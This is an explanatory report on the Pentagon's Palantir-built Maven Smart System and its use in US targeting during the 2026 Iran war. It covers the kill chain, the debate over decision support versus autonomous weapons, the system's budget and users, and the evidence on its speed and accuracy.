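# The Maven Smart System and US targeting in the Iran war

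## The Iran war, Project Maven and how US forces choose targets

The Maven Smart System (Maven) is software that US forces use to gather intelligence on a single map, pick targets and assign weapons to them. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, built most of it for the Pentagon. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Maven on a large scale in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CSIS drew on Pentagon demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents, press reports and a book of interviews by the journalist Katrina Manson. This is about the best public evidence available on the system,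 but a fair share of it comes from people with a stake in Maven's success.

### The war from February to December 2026

The United States and Israel jointly attacked Iran on 28 February. The opening strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many senior officials and commanders. The US called its part Operation Epic Fury. Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Israel, US bases and Arab states in the Gulf, and blocked the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage through which Gulf oil reaches the open sea. The heaviest bombing lasted a little under six weeks. The White House said US forces hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, a figure Klare (2026) repeats with some scepticism in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

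On 7 April (8 April in Iran), President Donald Trump announced a two-week ceasefire that Pakistan had mediated. Peace talks in Islamabad failed within days. The US Navy began a blockade of Iranian ports on 13 April, and on 21 April Trump extended the ceasefire without naming an end date.

US law requires a president who starts hostilities without Congress's approval to stop them within 60 days, and that deadline fell on 1 May. Trump told Congress that the deadline did not apply because the ceasefire had "terminated" the hostilities. Zengerle reported in *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed* (2026) that attacks were continuing at the time and US forces were still blockading Iranian ports. According to PBS News' *Trump says deadline for Congress to approve Iran war doesn't apply* (2026), Trump's own letter made clear that the war might be far from over. In June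 both houses of Congress, each with a narrow Republican majority, passed a resolution directing him to withdraw US forces from the conflict.

On 17 June Trump signed a memorandum of understanding with Iran. It gave the two sides 60 days to end the war and settle the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme, and for a few weeks it lifted the blockade. In a letter to Congress dated 10 July, Trump wrote that Iran had broken the memorandum by attacking commercial ships in the strait and that hostilities had resumed on 7 July. Other accounts date the collapse to 8 July. Zengerle reported that the administration regarded the letter as opening a new 60-day window for military action. On 13 July Trump announced that the blockade was back.

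Another truce followed the July fighting, but two major diplomatic efforts since February had produced only pauses and no lasting agreement, according to Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026). The 60-day ceasefire agreement expired on 17 August with no permanent deal in sight, according to Scripps News' *US-Iran 60-day ceasefire agreement expires with no permanent deal in sight* (2026). An Associated Press report published by WTOP News that day, *The 60-day deadline for an Iran peace deal is expiring* (2026), found no sign that the two sides were compromising on the Strait of Hormuz or had begun detailed nuclear talks.

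In early December 2026 the two sides are still exchanging strikes but have not returned to the intense fighting of the first weeks, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). Talks have stalled. CBS News' *Live Updates* reported that on 4 December Iran's top security official called his country's seven conditions for reopening the strait non-negotiable. CENTCOM said that its blockade had by then redirected at least 163 vessels, and that it had destroyed two Iranian mine-laying sea drones within a week. Trump argues that he does not need to resume military action or make a deal.

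News organisations differ on whether the war has ended. CNA's *US signals progress in talks with Iran to avert renewed war* (2026), published in early November, implies that it had stopped, while CBS News and ABC News describe it as not yet over. The second description fits the facts better. The mass bombing stopped in April, but smaller exchanges resumed in July and have never quite ceased, and no peace agreement exists. The administration's claim that hostilities "terminated" in the spring was a legal position that was obviously useful to it.

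### Project Maven

The software predates the war by several years. On 26 April 2017 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, signed a memo creating an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, soon known as Project Maven. Work worried about China's military use of artificial intelligence. The Pentagon also had far more cameras than people to watch the footage. Some drones filmed around the clock over Iraq and Afghanistan, and nobody ever reviewed what they recorded. To illustrate the scale, CSIS cites a 2022 statement by the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite imagery company, that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's pictures.

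Project Maven began with computer vision, software trained to find and label objects such as vehicles in images and video. The software was meant to sort through drone footage from the Middle East and pick out possible militant hideouts. Such software learns from examples that people have marked by hand, and by December 2017 the team had labelled some 150,000 images. The project also ran into the problem that radar, drone video, intercepted signals and written reports sat in separate systems with incompatible formats. Analysts sometimes carried printouts from one terminal to another. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project at the start, said in March 2026 that people used to spend about 97 percent of their time gathering the data and 3 percent analysing it. His figures are from memory, but they explain why the project expanded from recognising objects in video to bringing all the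 data together on one screen.

Google was an early partner, on a contract worth roughly $9 million. When its employees learned of the work, thousands signed a letter of protest and a few resigned. In June 2018 the company told staff that it would not renew the contract. Palantir, whose main business is combining large, messy datasets, stepped in shortly afterwards and has been the project's main industrial partner since. The Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract above $1 billion in May 2025. In March 2026, during the bombing of Iran, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered that the Maven Smart System become a program of record, meaning a formally approved acquisition with its own place in the defence budget. CSIS lists Google among the companies that have recently agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks.

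Project Maven and the Maven Smart System are sometimes confused because they share a name. Project Maven is the programme, which still includes work besides the platform, such as the models that recognise targets in imagery. The Maven Smart System is the platform on which users see the results. News reports about "Maven" in Iran nearly always mean the platform.

### From finding a target to striking it

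Soldiers call the sequence from finding a target to checking the result of a strike the kill chain. Versions differ in wording and in how many steps they list, but they cover the same work. For example, a satellite picture might show lorries coming and going at a warehouse on the Iranian coast. A person or a piece of software first has to notice this, a step called the find. Analysts then identify the place by comparing the picture with older images, intercepted communications and any existing files on the site, and conclude that the warehouse probably holds anti-ship missiles. They also fix its exact position, because a modern bomb will go to the coordinates it is given even if they are wrong.

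The next step is target vetting, which American doctrine splits in two. Intelligence staff first check that the evidence identifies the target correctly. Planners and lawyers then check whether striking it would serve the commander's aims and comply with the law and the rules of engagement. If the warehouse passes, staff add it to a list and rank it against the other targets. Its rank depends on the campaign, so a commander who wants the strait open will put it near the top, while one who is hunting long-range missiles may not.

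Planners then choose a weapon for the target. They work out what it would take to destroy the missiles inside, which aircraft or ships could deliver the weapon and when, and how far the blast would reach. They use the same calculation to estimate civilian harm. A smaller bomb, a different angle of attack or a strike at night may lower that estimate. A commander then approves or refuses the strike. If it is approved, a crew carries it out, and analysts study new images to judge whether the missiles were destroyed. If they were not, the warehouse goes back on the target list.

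All this can take months or minutes. In deliberate targeting, forces strike targets that staff have researched, checked and listed in advance. Air headquarters have traditionally built each day's plan of attack about three days ahead, using target files that may be years old. In dynamic targeting, forces strike targets that they find or confirm while operations are under way. The sea drone that CENTCOM destroyed on 29 November was a dynamic target. CENTCOM told ABC News and others that its forces watched Iran launch the craft, then hit it before it could lay any mines.

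Errors in dynamic targeting tend to come from the lack of time for checks. Deliberate targeting allows plenty of time, but a target's file may have gone out of date since an analyst wrote it, and a target that has already passed its checks tends to get less scrutiny than a new one. According to Klare, a preliminary CENTCOM assessment attributed the strike on a school in Minab on the first day of the war to an outdated record of this kind.

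One safeguard against such errors is the no-strike list, a register of places that US forces may not attack, such as hospitals, schools, places of worship, embassies and refugee camps. The list protects a school only if someone has recorded the building as a school. A site can lose its protection if the enemy uses it for military purposes, but this requires a new decision. A separate list covers lawful targets that forces may hit only under stated conditions, such as a power station that a commander wants damaged but repairable.

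These procedures rest on three duties in the law of armed conflict. Distinction requires an attacker to tell military targets from civilians and civilian property, and to aim only at the military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. The duty to take precautions requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target, choose means that spare civilians, warn them where circumstances permit, and call off a strike once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. These duties are set out most fully in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that the United States signed but never ratified, but the Pentagon's manual on the law of war binds American forces to all three. Whether an attacker has met them depends largely on what he knew or should have found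 out at the time. An honest mistake about a building is therefore not automatically a crime, and a good deal depends on how hard the attackers tried to check.

The president delegates authority to approve strikes through the secretary of defense to the regional commander, who in this war is Admiral Brad Cooper of CENTCOM. Cooper can delegate it to commanders below him, and the rules of engagement set out who may approve what. Targets usually go back up the chain if they are politically sensitive or if a strike is expected to cause high civilian harm. Military lawyers advise on these decisions but do not make them, and the analyst who found the target cannot order a strike on it. Troops under attack may shoot back without this approval. Rules of engagement are normally secret, so outsiders cannot tell how far down the ranks the authority to approve strikes on Iran went.

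Software does not change who holds that power, but it can let them use it very quickly. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, as CSIS describes them, a Maven user selects a target that the software has detected, compares the weapons within reach and orders the strike, all on one screen. The description includes no separate step for vetting or legal review. That is weak evidence that no such step exists, since a demonstration is partly an advertisement and has little reason to show a legal review. Still, vetting and approval are the steps where a person is supposed to catch a mistake, and less is publicly known about them than about the other steps.

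### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Maven is, by every public description, a decision-support system, meaning software that informs or recommends a decision that a person formally makes. Klare uses that term for it, and the Pentagon officers who led Project Maven in its early years presented it the same way. People debating AI in the Iran war nonetheless often treat Maven as a machine that decides whom to kill.

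The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon, by contrast, as a weapon system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The US Navy's Phalanx gun is a nearly pure example. In its automatic mode it detects an incoming missile, tracks it and opens fire, and sailors can do little except switch it off. A guided bomb does not qualify, however advanced its steering, because a person chose its target.

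Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, fell out with the Pentagon in 2026 partly because it would not drop its restriction on fully autonomous lethal weapons. At the time, the Pentagon was using Claude within Maven for the war in Iran. The restriction did not prevent this, because a person still gave the orders. Someone who heard only that Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons might well have concluded that Claude had no part in targeting.

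Human approval of a target does not by itself show that anyone examined it carefully. Klare writes that human officers "supposedly" review every target before a strike, and he quotes Nilza Amaral, a researcher at the London institute Chatham House, who worries that approval "could end up just being a mere formality". This risk is known as automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The definition of decision support covers both a commander who approves a recommendation after ten seconds and one who spends an hour on it. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and a review by senior officials before the Pentagon builds or fields certain autonomous weapons. But the directive applies to weapon systems, and on an ordinary reading it does not cover software that only recommends targets to a person.

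The two categories are similar in engineering terms. Maven can already flag a target, suggest a weapon and pass a human order directly to the unit that will fire. If the Pentagon let the software issue that order without a person choosing the target, the same sensors and models would become part of an autonomous weapon, and the directive would then apply.

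## How the Maven Smart System turns sensor data into a strike

Before Maven, US analysts found targets and planners matched weapons to them, often with software. Maven put these jobs on one screen and automated parts of them. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated the platform on video in March 2026. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) includes much of his commentary. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that the video was an "extended Palantir commercial" and did not show the full scope of what Maven does. The video is decent evidence of which functions the software has, but poor evidence of how a headquarters uses them in a war.

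### Why the Pentagon wanted a single screen

Project Maven grew out of a backlog of unwatched footage, caused partly by the limits of human attention. Stanley, who once led the project, said of people who stare at screens for 16 hours a day: "They get lazy, they get tired, they get distracted, they miss things." Maven's computer vision scans footage first and flags whatever seems worth an analyst's time. Software can now do most of the routine counting of vehicles and people in an image, according to CSIS.

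Incompatible data formats also slowed analysts, who had to work out by hand whether a drone, a ground radar and a satellite had seen one lorry or three. Maven converts the feeds so that every observation appears at its location on a shared map.

After a target was identified, its details still had to reach the people who could strike it. Stanley said that this used to take "eight or nine systems", with staff "literally moving detections left and right" between them. In *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, Croxton (2026) reports that by September he put the number of systems Maven had replaced at "six, eight, ten", so the figure is rough. Copying a target's details between systems is slow and invites mistakes, but each transfer also made somebody look at the target again. Nobody designed the transfers as a safeguard, and it is hard to know how many errors people caught that way.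 Still, a platform that removes them has to check targets at some other point.

### Data feeds and the shared map

Suppose a lorry carrying anti-ship missiles leaves a warehouse on the Iranian coast at night and parks among some workshops a few miles away. Maven needs data about the area before it can help anyone find the lorry. CENTCOM's installation drew on 179 distinct sources in 2024, according to Katrina Manson's reporting, cited by CSIS. People in the industry told CSIS that the number has since risen significantly. Pentagon officials wrote of "thousands of discrete data streams" in budget papers quoted in DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026). The two figures need not conflict, since the larger one covers the whole platform rather than a single headquarters in 2024, and may count every camera separately.

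Maven's data feeds include drone video, satellite images, troop records and supply status, according to *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026). Radar and infrared sensors let the system see through cloud, and it can also take in mobile device location data and social media posts, according to *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

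At this step the system translates, stores and displays the data. People decide which feeds to connect, and each user chooses which kinds of data to show on the map. In the example, an analyst might show the night's radar images, recent drone video and existing files on nearby buildings.

Outdated data is the most likely source of error at this stage. A radar image from an hour ago and a building record from ten years ago can appear side by side on the same map, and a user who does not check the dates may trust them equally. Two feeds can also seem to confirm each other when both derive from the same report. A broken feed leaves a blank area on the map, which users can easily mistake for an area with no activity. These errors can all occur without enemy interference, but an enemy who managed to falsify a feed would also introduce false data at this stage.

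### The yellow box

Next, a computer-vision model searches the images for the kinds of objects it was trained to detect. It labels each one it finds, for example as a "missile launcher", and the object appears on the user's screen in a yellow box. According to the DeepLearning.AI article, Maven outlines friendly forces, schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones in blue.

The two colours probably use different kinds of information. A model can recognise a launcher from its shape but can rarely tell a school from an office block by the roof, so a blue outline around a school most likely comes from the no-strike list. A school missing from that list would probably have no blue outline.

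The model can draw a box around the wrong object, such as a water tanker with a long cylindrical body. It can also miss the launcher altogether, which is harder to catch because there is no box for an analyst to check. An analyst watching the whole video might still notice the launcher, but one who looks only at the boxes is much less likely to.

Both errors become more common when the scenery differs from the training pictures. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, describes models that succeeded 70 percent of the time in Afghanistan but only 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Snow in Ukraine and Russian tanks that had lost their turrets also caused problems. The remedy is more training data, but a single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labeled images.

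### The analyst's answer

An analyst now has to confirm or reject the models' label in Maven's interface, a process that CSIS describes as quick and straightforward. In the example, the analyst opens the box, compares the radar image with the drone video, sees a heavy lorry with tubes on its back and accepts the label. Maven records the decision and shows it to everyone else viewing the map.

Confirming the software's label is easy, which is a selling point and also a risk. An analyst who sees the word "launcher" before studying the picture checks whether that label fits instead of working out what the object is. If the software has been right about the last fifty boxes, he will probably spend less time on the next one. This is automation bias, and it can't be detected from the record because careless and careful confirmations look the same there.

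An analyst who confirms the label has agreed only that the object looks like a launcher. It takes other evidence, and usually other people, to establish whether the tubes hold missiles, whether the vehicle is a decoy and whether the workshops around it are empty.

Operators' training may not prepare them to interpret overhead imagery. Mike Clowser, who leads the US Army's training plan for Maven, said the system "is being fielded so fast" that instructors had to deliver training as quickly as possible. The U.S. Army reported in *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* that senior instructors were developing a standardised eight-hour course for operators. Eight hours may be enough to learn the software, but learning to interpret overhead imagery takes far longer.

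### From a detection to a proposed target

Stanley described the next step in his demonstration as "left click, right click, left click", after which the object "magically" becomes a detection and moves into a workflow. The software creates an entry that moves from one stage to the next, so intelligence staff, planners and commanders can all work on the same one. A person decides that the lorry is worth proposing as a target.

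Other staff are then supposed to vet the proposal and work it into the plan of attack. In Forecast International's *AI in Iran*, the defence analyst Vincent Carchidi argues that Maven compresses at least some of these stages, but he calls his picture of how the system fits together "somewhat speculative".

At this stage, planners may mistake a tentative label for a fact. The lorry's label was a model's best guess, and one analyst agreed with it. Once the lorry is listed as a "missile launcher", a planner who never saw the original picture has little reason to doubt it. Any doubts the analyst had are lost unless he wrote them down and somebody later reads the note.

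The warehouse that the lorry came from could reach the same list by a different route. If an analyst recorded it as a military site years ago, planners can take it straight from the database without a model recognising it or anyone confirming a yellow box. This can bypass whatever protection those two steps provide.

### Choosing a weapon and ordering the strike

Maven next compares the aircraft, ships and other forces that could hit the target. CSIS describes an algorithm that recommends and ranks them using constraints such as time to strike, distance and fuel. For example, a drone circling nearby might be able to fire at the lorry within five minutes. Two fighters might need twenty minutes and a refuelling aircraft, and a ship's missile might take longer still. The software would rank the drone first, and a person would accept that option or choose another.

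The ranking depends on accurate information. If the system still shows fuel that the drone has since burned, its first choice may be impossible. Even an accurate ranking by time, distance and fuel does not measure what the explosion will do to people in the workshops. According to *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute in London, Maven hosts tools, many of them using AI, for tasks that include estimating civilian harm. But the public descriptions do not explain whether such an estimate affects the ranking or only appears beside it. The difference matters because a commander in a hurry will probably start with the option at the top.

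In an Air Force experiment separate from Maven, participants built AI tools to help operators find the best available weapon for a target. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *DAF BATTLE NETWORK ‘as lethal as ever,’ says C3BM leader* quotes a senior officer on the staff of the Space Force's chief as saying of the tools' plans, "Some were viable and some were not." He expected more careful coding and testing to reduce the number of bad plans. The tools were quick prototypes, so the result is not an estimate of Maven's error rate, but it does show that a computer-generated plan can look complete and still be unusable.

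A person then orders the strike. In the Pentagon's demonstrations the user does this inside Maven, but it is less certain that US forces normally work that way. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), a former senior defence official distinguished a platform that gives commanders a picture of the situation from one through which they command. The official said that Maven "could, in theory" become the second kind, with staff "doing targeting off of it" and not just producing targets for people to review elsewhere. The official said this in April 2026, weeks after the demonstration. The public record does not show whether the official's knowledge was out of date or the video showed a function that commanders did not yet use routinely.

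The person who orders the strike is likely to see a finished entry with a label, a location and a recommended weapon. The entry looks equally tidy whether the evidence behind it is strong or weak. It may also be out of date, because a lorry could have driven off since the last image or workers could have arrived for the morning shift.

### Checking the result

After the strike, the user watches the target through the same sensors that found it. Software can help assess the damage, and a person makes the final judgement.

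Damage assessment tests whether the weapon hit what it was aimed at, but it can fail to reveal that the target was wrong. If the missile missed, the picture will show an intact lorry. But if it hit a water tanker that everyone believed to be a launcher, the picture will show a burning wreck in the right place, and the staff may well record a success. They may make the same mistake with a decoy, or with a building whose use has changed since its file was last updated. To discover that the target was wrong, someone needs fresh evidence, such as secondary explosions, intercepted messages or reports from the ground.

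### The recognition models and the phrase "AI targeting system"

The models that produce the yellow boxes are separate software from the platform that displays them. When the Pentagon split responsibility for Project Maven in 2022, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the US government, took over the work on computer-vision models. The Chief Digital and AI Office, which Stanley now heads, paid for the Maven licences and managed the platform's text-based functions. CSIS calls the recognition work Maven Automated Target Recognition and treats it as one of many feeds into the platform. Maven can also accept detections from outside developers. In an example Palantir published in March 2026, Maven received detections from an external AI system, and users could ask a language model about them in ordinary words.

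The names are easy to confuse. Palantir said in 2024 that Project Maven had moved to the NGA the year before and become a program of record "called Maven". The March 2026 order made the Maven Smart System a program of record too. Manson told DefenseScoop that, as she read the order, nothing should change for the NGA's Maven, but that she would be looking into it.

A recognition model's accuracy figure doesn't measure the accuracy of Maven as a whole. US forces could bomb the wrong building because of an old file even if the model labelled nearly every launcher correctly. Palantir's software could also work perfectly while displaying another organisation's mistake. A new model can change the quality of the detection boxes overnight, even though the interface looks the same.

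Some analysts therefore object when journalists call Maven an "AI targeting system". Carchidi considers the label a mistake because Maven combines many modules, only some of which use AI in any meaningful sense. RUSI's researchers similarly say that no algorithm turns all the raw data into a finished, approved target. They list separate AI-enabled tasks, including fusing intelligence, tracking objects, generating plans and assessing strikes, which are automated to different degrees. The former official who disliked Stanley's video complained that it led viewers to believe, mistakenly, that AI was running the war.

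Maven does much besides targeting. Palantir's documentation, which CSIS reviewed, lists six basic capabilities. These include target management and computer-vision detections, but also machine-assisted disclosure, which helps staff work out which intelligence they may share with allies. Edwards (2026) reports in *Cameron Stanley* that by September 2026 Stanley was describing uses in logistics, supply chains, force readiness and budgeting. Stanley said the war with Iran had shown the need for a clearer view of the Pentagon's stock of munitions.

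The objection is sound but easy to take too far. Carchidi himself lists generating targets as one of Maven's three core functions, alongside matching munitions to them and assessing the damage. It is fair to call Maven a targeting system that contains AI and also does other things. His larger worry, which applies whatever Maven is called, is that a reliable system can still be dangerous if people use it too fast to check how a target got onto the list. The RUSI paper classes a strike based on faulty historical data as a human error. It is right that people are responsible, but a platform that shows everybody the same bad record at once makes that error easier to act on.

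### Users, contracts and the 2027 budget

Maven took shape in exercises run by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, according to *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year contract with Palantir, worth up to $480 million, to give thousands of people at five combatant commands access to Maven (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). Combatant commands are the top-level headquarters, such as CENTCOM, that run US military operations. A year later the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. The ceiling is the most the government may order under the contract, not the amount it has spent. By March 2026 all the combatant commands were using Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With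 Focus on Maven* (2026).

Maven reportedly passed 20,000 users in May 2025. James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defense, put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September, according to Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. Between those dates, CSIS estimated roughly 80,000 by applying Palantir's claim that the user base doubles every six months to the May 2025 figure.

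Mazol linked the latest jump to Operation Epic Fury. The figures only partly support this. The number of users grew about two and a half times in the eight months before January and roughly doubled in the eight months after it, so percentage growth was, if anything, slightly faster before the war. But more people joined after January, and the war may have sustained a pace that would otherwise have slowed. Many of the 100,000 users presumably track supplies, check the weather or look up where units are rather than choose targets, but the Pentagon has not published a breakdown.

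Feinberg's order to make Maven a program of record was meant to provide the stability that growth on this scale needed. His four-page memo of 9 March, which DefenseScoop obtained, set a deadline of the end of September. It contained almost two dozen instructions, including ones to move oversight and administration from the NGA to the Chief Digital and AI Office and all of the platform's contracts to an existing Army agreement. Feinberg wrote that the new status would bring stable funding, "rigorous testing and evaluation standards" and clear lines of accountability. He presented Maven as central to Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's long-running plan to connect the sensors, weapons and commanders of all the armed services.

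Outside experts had mixed feelings. Virginia Burger of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said that Maven was now in "as permanent a position as a program can get". Emelia Probasco, a researcher at CSET and former naval officer, thought the order would finally push the armed services to organise training and maintenance. But she also thought Maven had become popular because it had so little structure, and wondered whether its new status would stifle it. The former senior official quoted earlier by DefenseScoop worried that if Maven became the one platform on which everything else ran, it would lock the Pentagon into Palantir "for a decade". That concern is reasonable, because the Pentagon pays for licences to use Maven, which Stanley had called Palantir's "software-as-a-service product", even though a Marine Corps message in October described it as "government-owned".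 Owning the data would do little to reduce the Pentagon's dependence on Palantir if no other company's software could run the headquarters.

The Pentagon has not been transparent about the transition. In August, DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) identified Colonel Molly Solsbury, a former Army intelligence commander, as the new director. With less than two months left before Feinberg's deadline, a Pentagon official said the department was still evaluating "programmatic options" and did not say whether every combatant command had the latest version. The Marine Corps nevertheless extended access from 1 October to authorised staff at every level of the commands its order covered.

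The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, includes Maven in a $58.5 billion request for AI in its *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book*. Of that sum, $2.3 billion is for Maven and the Joint Fires Network together, according to a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*. The Joint Fires Network is a separate battle-management system that also connects intelligence with weapons, so news reports that attribute the whole $2.3 billion to Maven overstate its share.

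More detailed budget papers, which DefenseScoop examined in May, include more than $2 billion for command software. Over $1.5 billion of that would expand access to Maven. The command-software line was about $103 million in the 2025 budget year and $240 million in 2026, so the request would increase it more than eightfold in one year. The Pentagon also plans to ask for over $1.9 billion a year from 2028 to 2031. *Pentagon seeks $2.3 billion for Maven AI battlefield system* spreads the $2.3 billion over five years, which is hard to reconcile with the budget papers, where the command-software line alone totals more than $9 billion over that period. These sums are all requests or plans, and Congress decides how much the Pentagon gets.

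A shortage of secure computing power also limits growth. Mazol said it was one of the department's biggest difficulties, because the department cannot train a model on classified data in an ordinary commercial data centre. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide the wider plan that Maven is meant to anchor, and was not tracking the plan's progress towards specific goals.

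NATO has bought its own version from Palantir without a competition, in a process that took only six months, according to Rozouvan, in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*. Maven was by then already active in nine member countries. *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that NATO's version reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026 and received security accreditation for classified networks. Colonel Arnel David, the American officer who directs the alliance's Maven task force, said that NATO could now use it "for everything, including exercises, missions and activities". The accreditation means that NATO trusts the system to protect secrets, but it does not test whether the objects in the yellow boxes are labelled correctly.

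## What was known of Maven's speed and accuracy before the war

Before the bombing of Iran, most public evidence on Maven's speed came from one army corps and its exercises. The evidence on accuracy was a few figures that soldiers and officials had given journalists. More evidence came out in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book and in a November study of American strikes in Somalia. None of these sources measured speed and error in the same operation, so it is hard to tell whether the faster work was also less accurate.

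### The Scarlet Dragon exercises

The 18th Airborne Corps is a US Army formation that deploys at short notice. According to the U.S. Department of War, its Scarlet Dragon exercises began in 2020 as a tabletop exercise in the headquarters basement and now take place three times a year. Participants practise the whole sequence from finding a target to firing on it. CSET describes them building up from simple simulations to live fire at practice targets. In the first live-fire exercise, a rocket destroyed a decommissioned tank. This was the first time American soldiers had struck a target that an AI program had found and identified, according to a Bloomberg account carried by OODA Loop.

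That first attempt took 743 minutes. In August 2024 C4ISRNET, a defence technology publication, quoted an officer as saying that the corps could now do the same in under a minute. This is a very large improvement, even though measuring from a first attempt with untried software makes it look larger.

The best-known result comes from Emelia Probasco's 2024 study for CSET. A targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the cell that handled fleeting targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That earlier cell had more than 2,000 staff behind it, and many in the military consider it the most efficient in American history.

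Probasco did not publish the measurements behind this comparison. She set out to explain how the corps got the software built, and wrote that details of its use were not appropriate to publish. Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, watched one development exercise and received data from the corps, which was a formal partner in the research. The study gives the number of people who took part, but not how many targets they handled, how long each target took or how many they got wrong, and it does not define "performance".

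The two headcounts may not cover the same kinds of work. CSET counts 20 people in the cell itself, but says that the 2003 cell "benefitted from" its 2,000, which could include many people in supporting jobs. The 20 also relied on the work of others. At least 21 companies worked on the software, and some of their engineers sat beside the soldiers during exercises. Other people collected the satellite images and labelled the training pictures. Maven probably saved a lot of labour, but these numbers do not show a hundredfold gain in productivity.

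### Forty-five seconds per target

Manson reported for Bloomberg in February 2024 that a senior targeting officer thought he could decide on 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it. That is 45 seconds per target with Maven, compared with two minutes without it. The figures are his own estimate, and nothing published suggests that anyone timed him. Manson told Tech Policy Press that she had visited the corps in about 2023 and seen an unclassified demonstration of Maven, so the estimate may date from that visit.

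If he used to spend the other 75 seconds studying the picture, the faster rate removes part of the check, but nothing is lost if he spent them copying coordinates from one system to another. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book, repeats an officer's description of agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." That sounds more like a loss of checking than of copying, though it is a single remark.

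According to CSET, Army leaders wanted units to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as to choose one. At 80 decisions an hour each, 13 people working without a pause could do this, compared with 34 at the old rate. A cell of 20 could therefore reach the goal in principle, with seven people left for other work.

CSIS relates a bigger claim from Manson's book. An unnamed official at the NGA, the agency that took over Project Maven's computer-vision work, told Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that large language models had added a further fivefold increase. By the official's account, the number of targets a day rose from fewer than 100 to about 1,000, and then to 5,000. GZERO Media (2026) attributes the last two figures to Manson and describes them as the number of targets the system could "process" in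 a day. "Process" might mean flagging a target, vetting it or approving a strike, which involve very different amounts of work.

The official's agency had an obvious interest in the result. CSIS also says the first day's strikes on Iran were a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but this may be the same claim repeated rather than separate evidence.

The tenfold increase and the targeting officer's estimate, which amounts to a factor of only 2.7, can both be right. Even at 30 an hour, one desk staffed around the clock could decide on 720 targets a day, so slow decisions cannot have kept the old total below 100. Finding targets and preparing the files must have taken most of the time. Once software speeds up that work, the human decision becomes the slow step, and commanders in a hurry will want to shorten it. According to GZERO Media, Manson thinks the ability to verify or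 cross-check is quietly eroding.

The war in Ukraine provides a rough check on these claims. From 2022 the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to find Russian equipment and passed the locations to Ukrainian forces as "points of interest". According to Kraus, it passed on 70 on some days, and the most in one day was 267. Even that is well short of 1,000, although American caution about entering the war may have limited the total more than the software did.

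### What practice targets leave out

Hitting a decommissioned tank quickly on an army range shows that soldiers can find a tank and get a rocket to it. With no civilians nearby, they do not have to work out who is inside a building or whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. These judgements take time in a real war, so a crew that does not have to make them will look faster.

Unlike a practice target, a real enemy hides launchers, builds decoys and may plant false reports. Exercise organisers can assign a team to do this, but CSET's account doesn't mention one. People who can make 80 decisions an hour for an afternoon may also be unable to keep up that pace on the third night of a campaign.

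Mistakes are easier to measure in an exercise than in a war, however, because the organisers know what every object on the range is and can count the wrong labels exactly. CSET reports that a company called MORSE tested the software continuously, so error rates probably exist, but the study does not include any. According to the study, soldiers saw an algorithm's performance drop when the weather changed, and the developers quickly improved it. Operators also switched algorithms off when they noticed accuracy falling. Those operators knew the software well enough to distrust it, but newly trained users in a headquarters might not.

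### The recognition models against human analysts

The earliest public accuracy figures date from December 2017, when Project Maven tried its models on video from small ScanEagle drones in the Middle East. The team refined the algorithm six times in about eight days, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017). Over those days, the share of people, cars and buildings it identified correctly rose from about 60 percent to about 80 percent, according to a summary posted by Kummer (2017).

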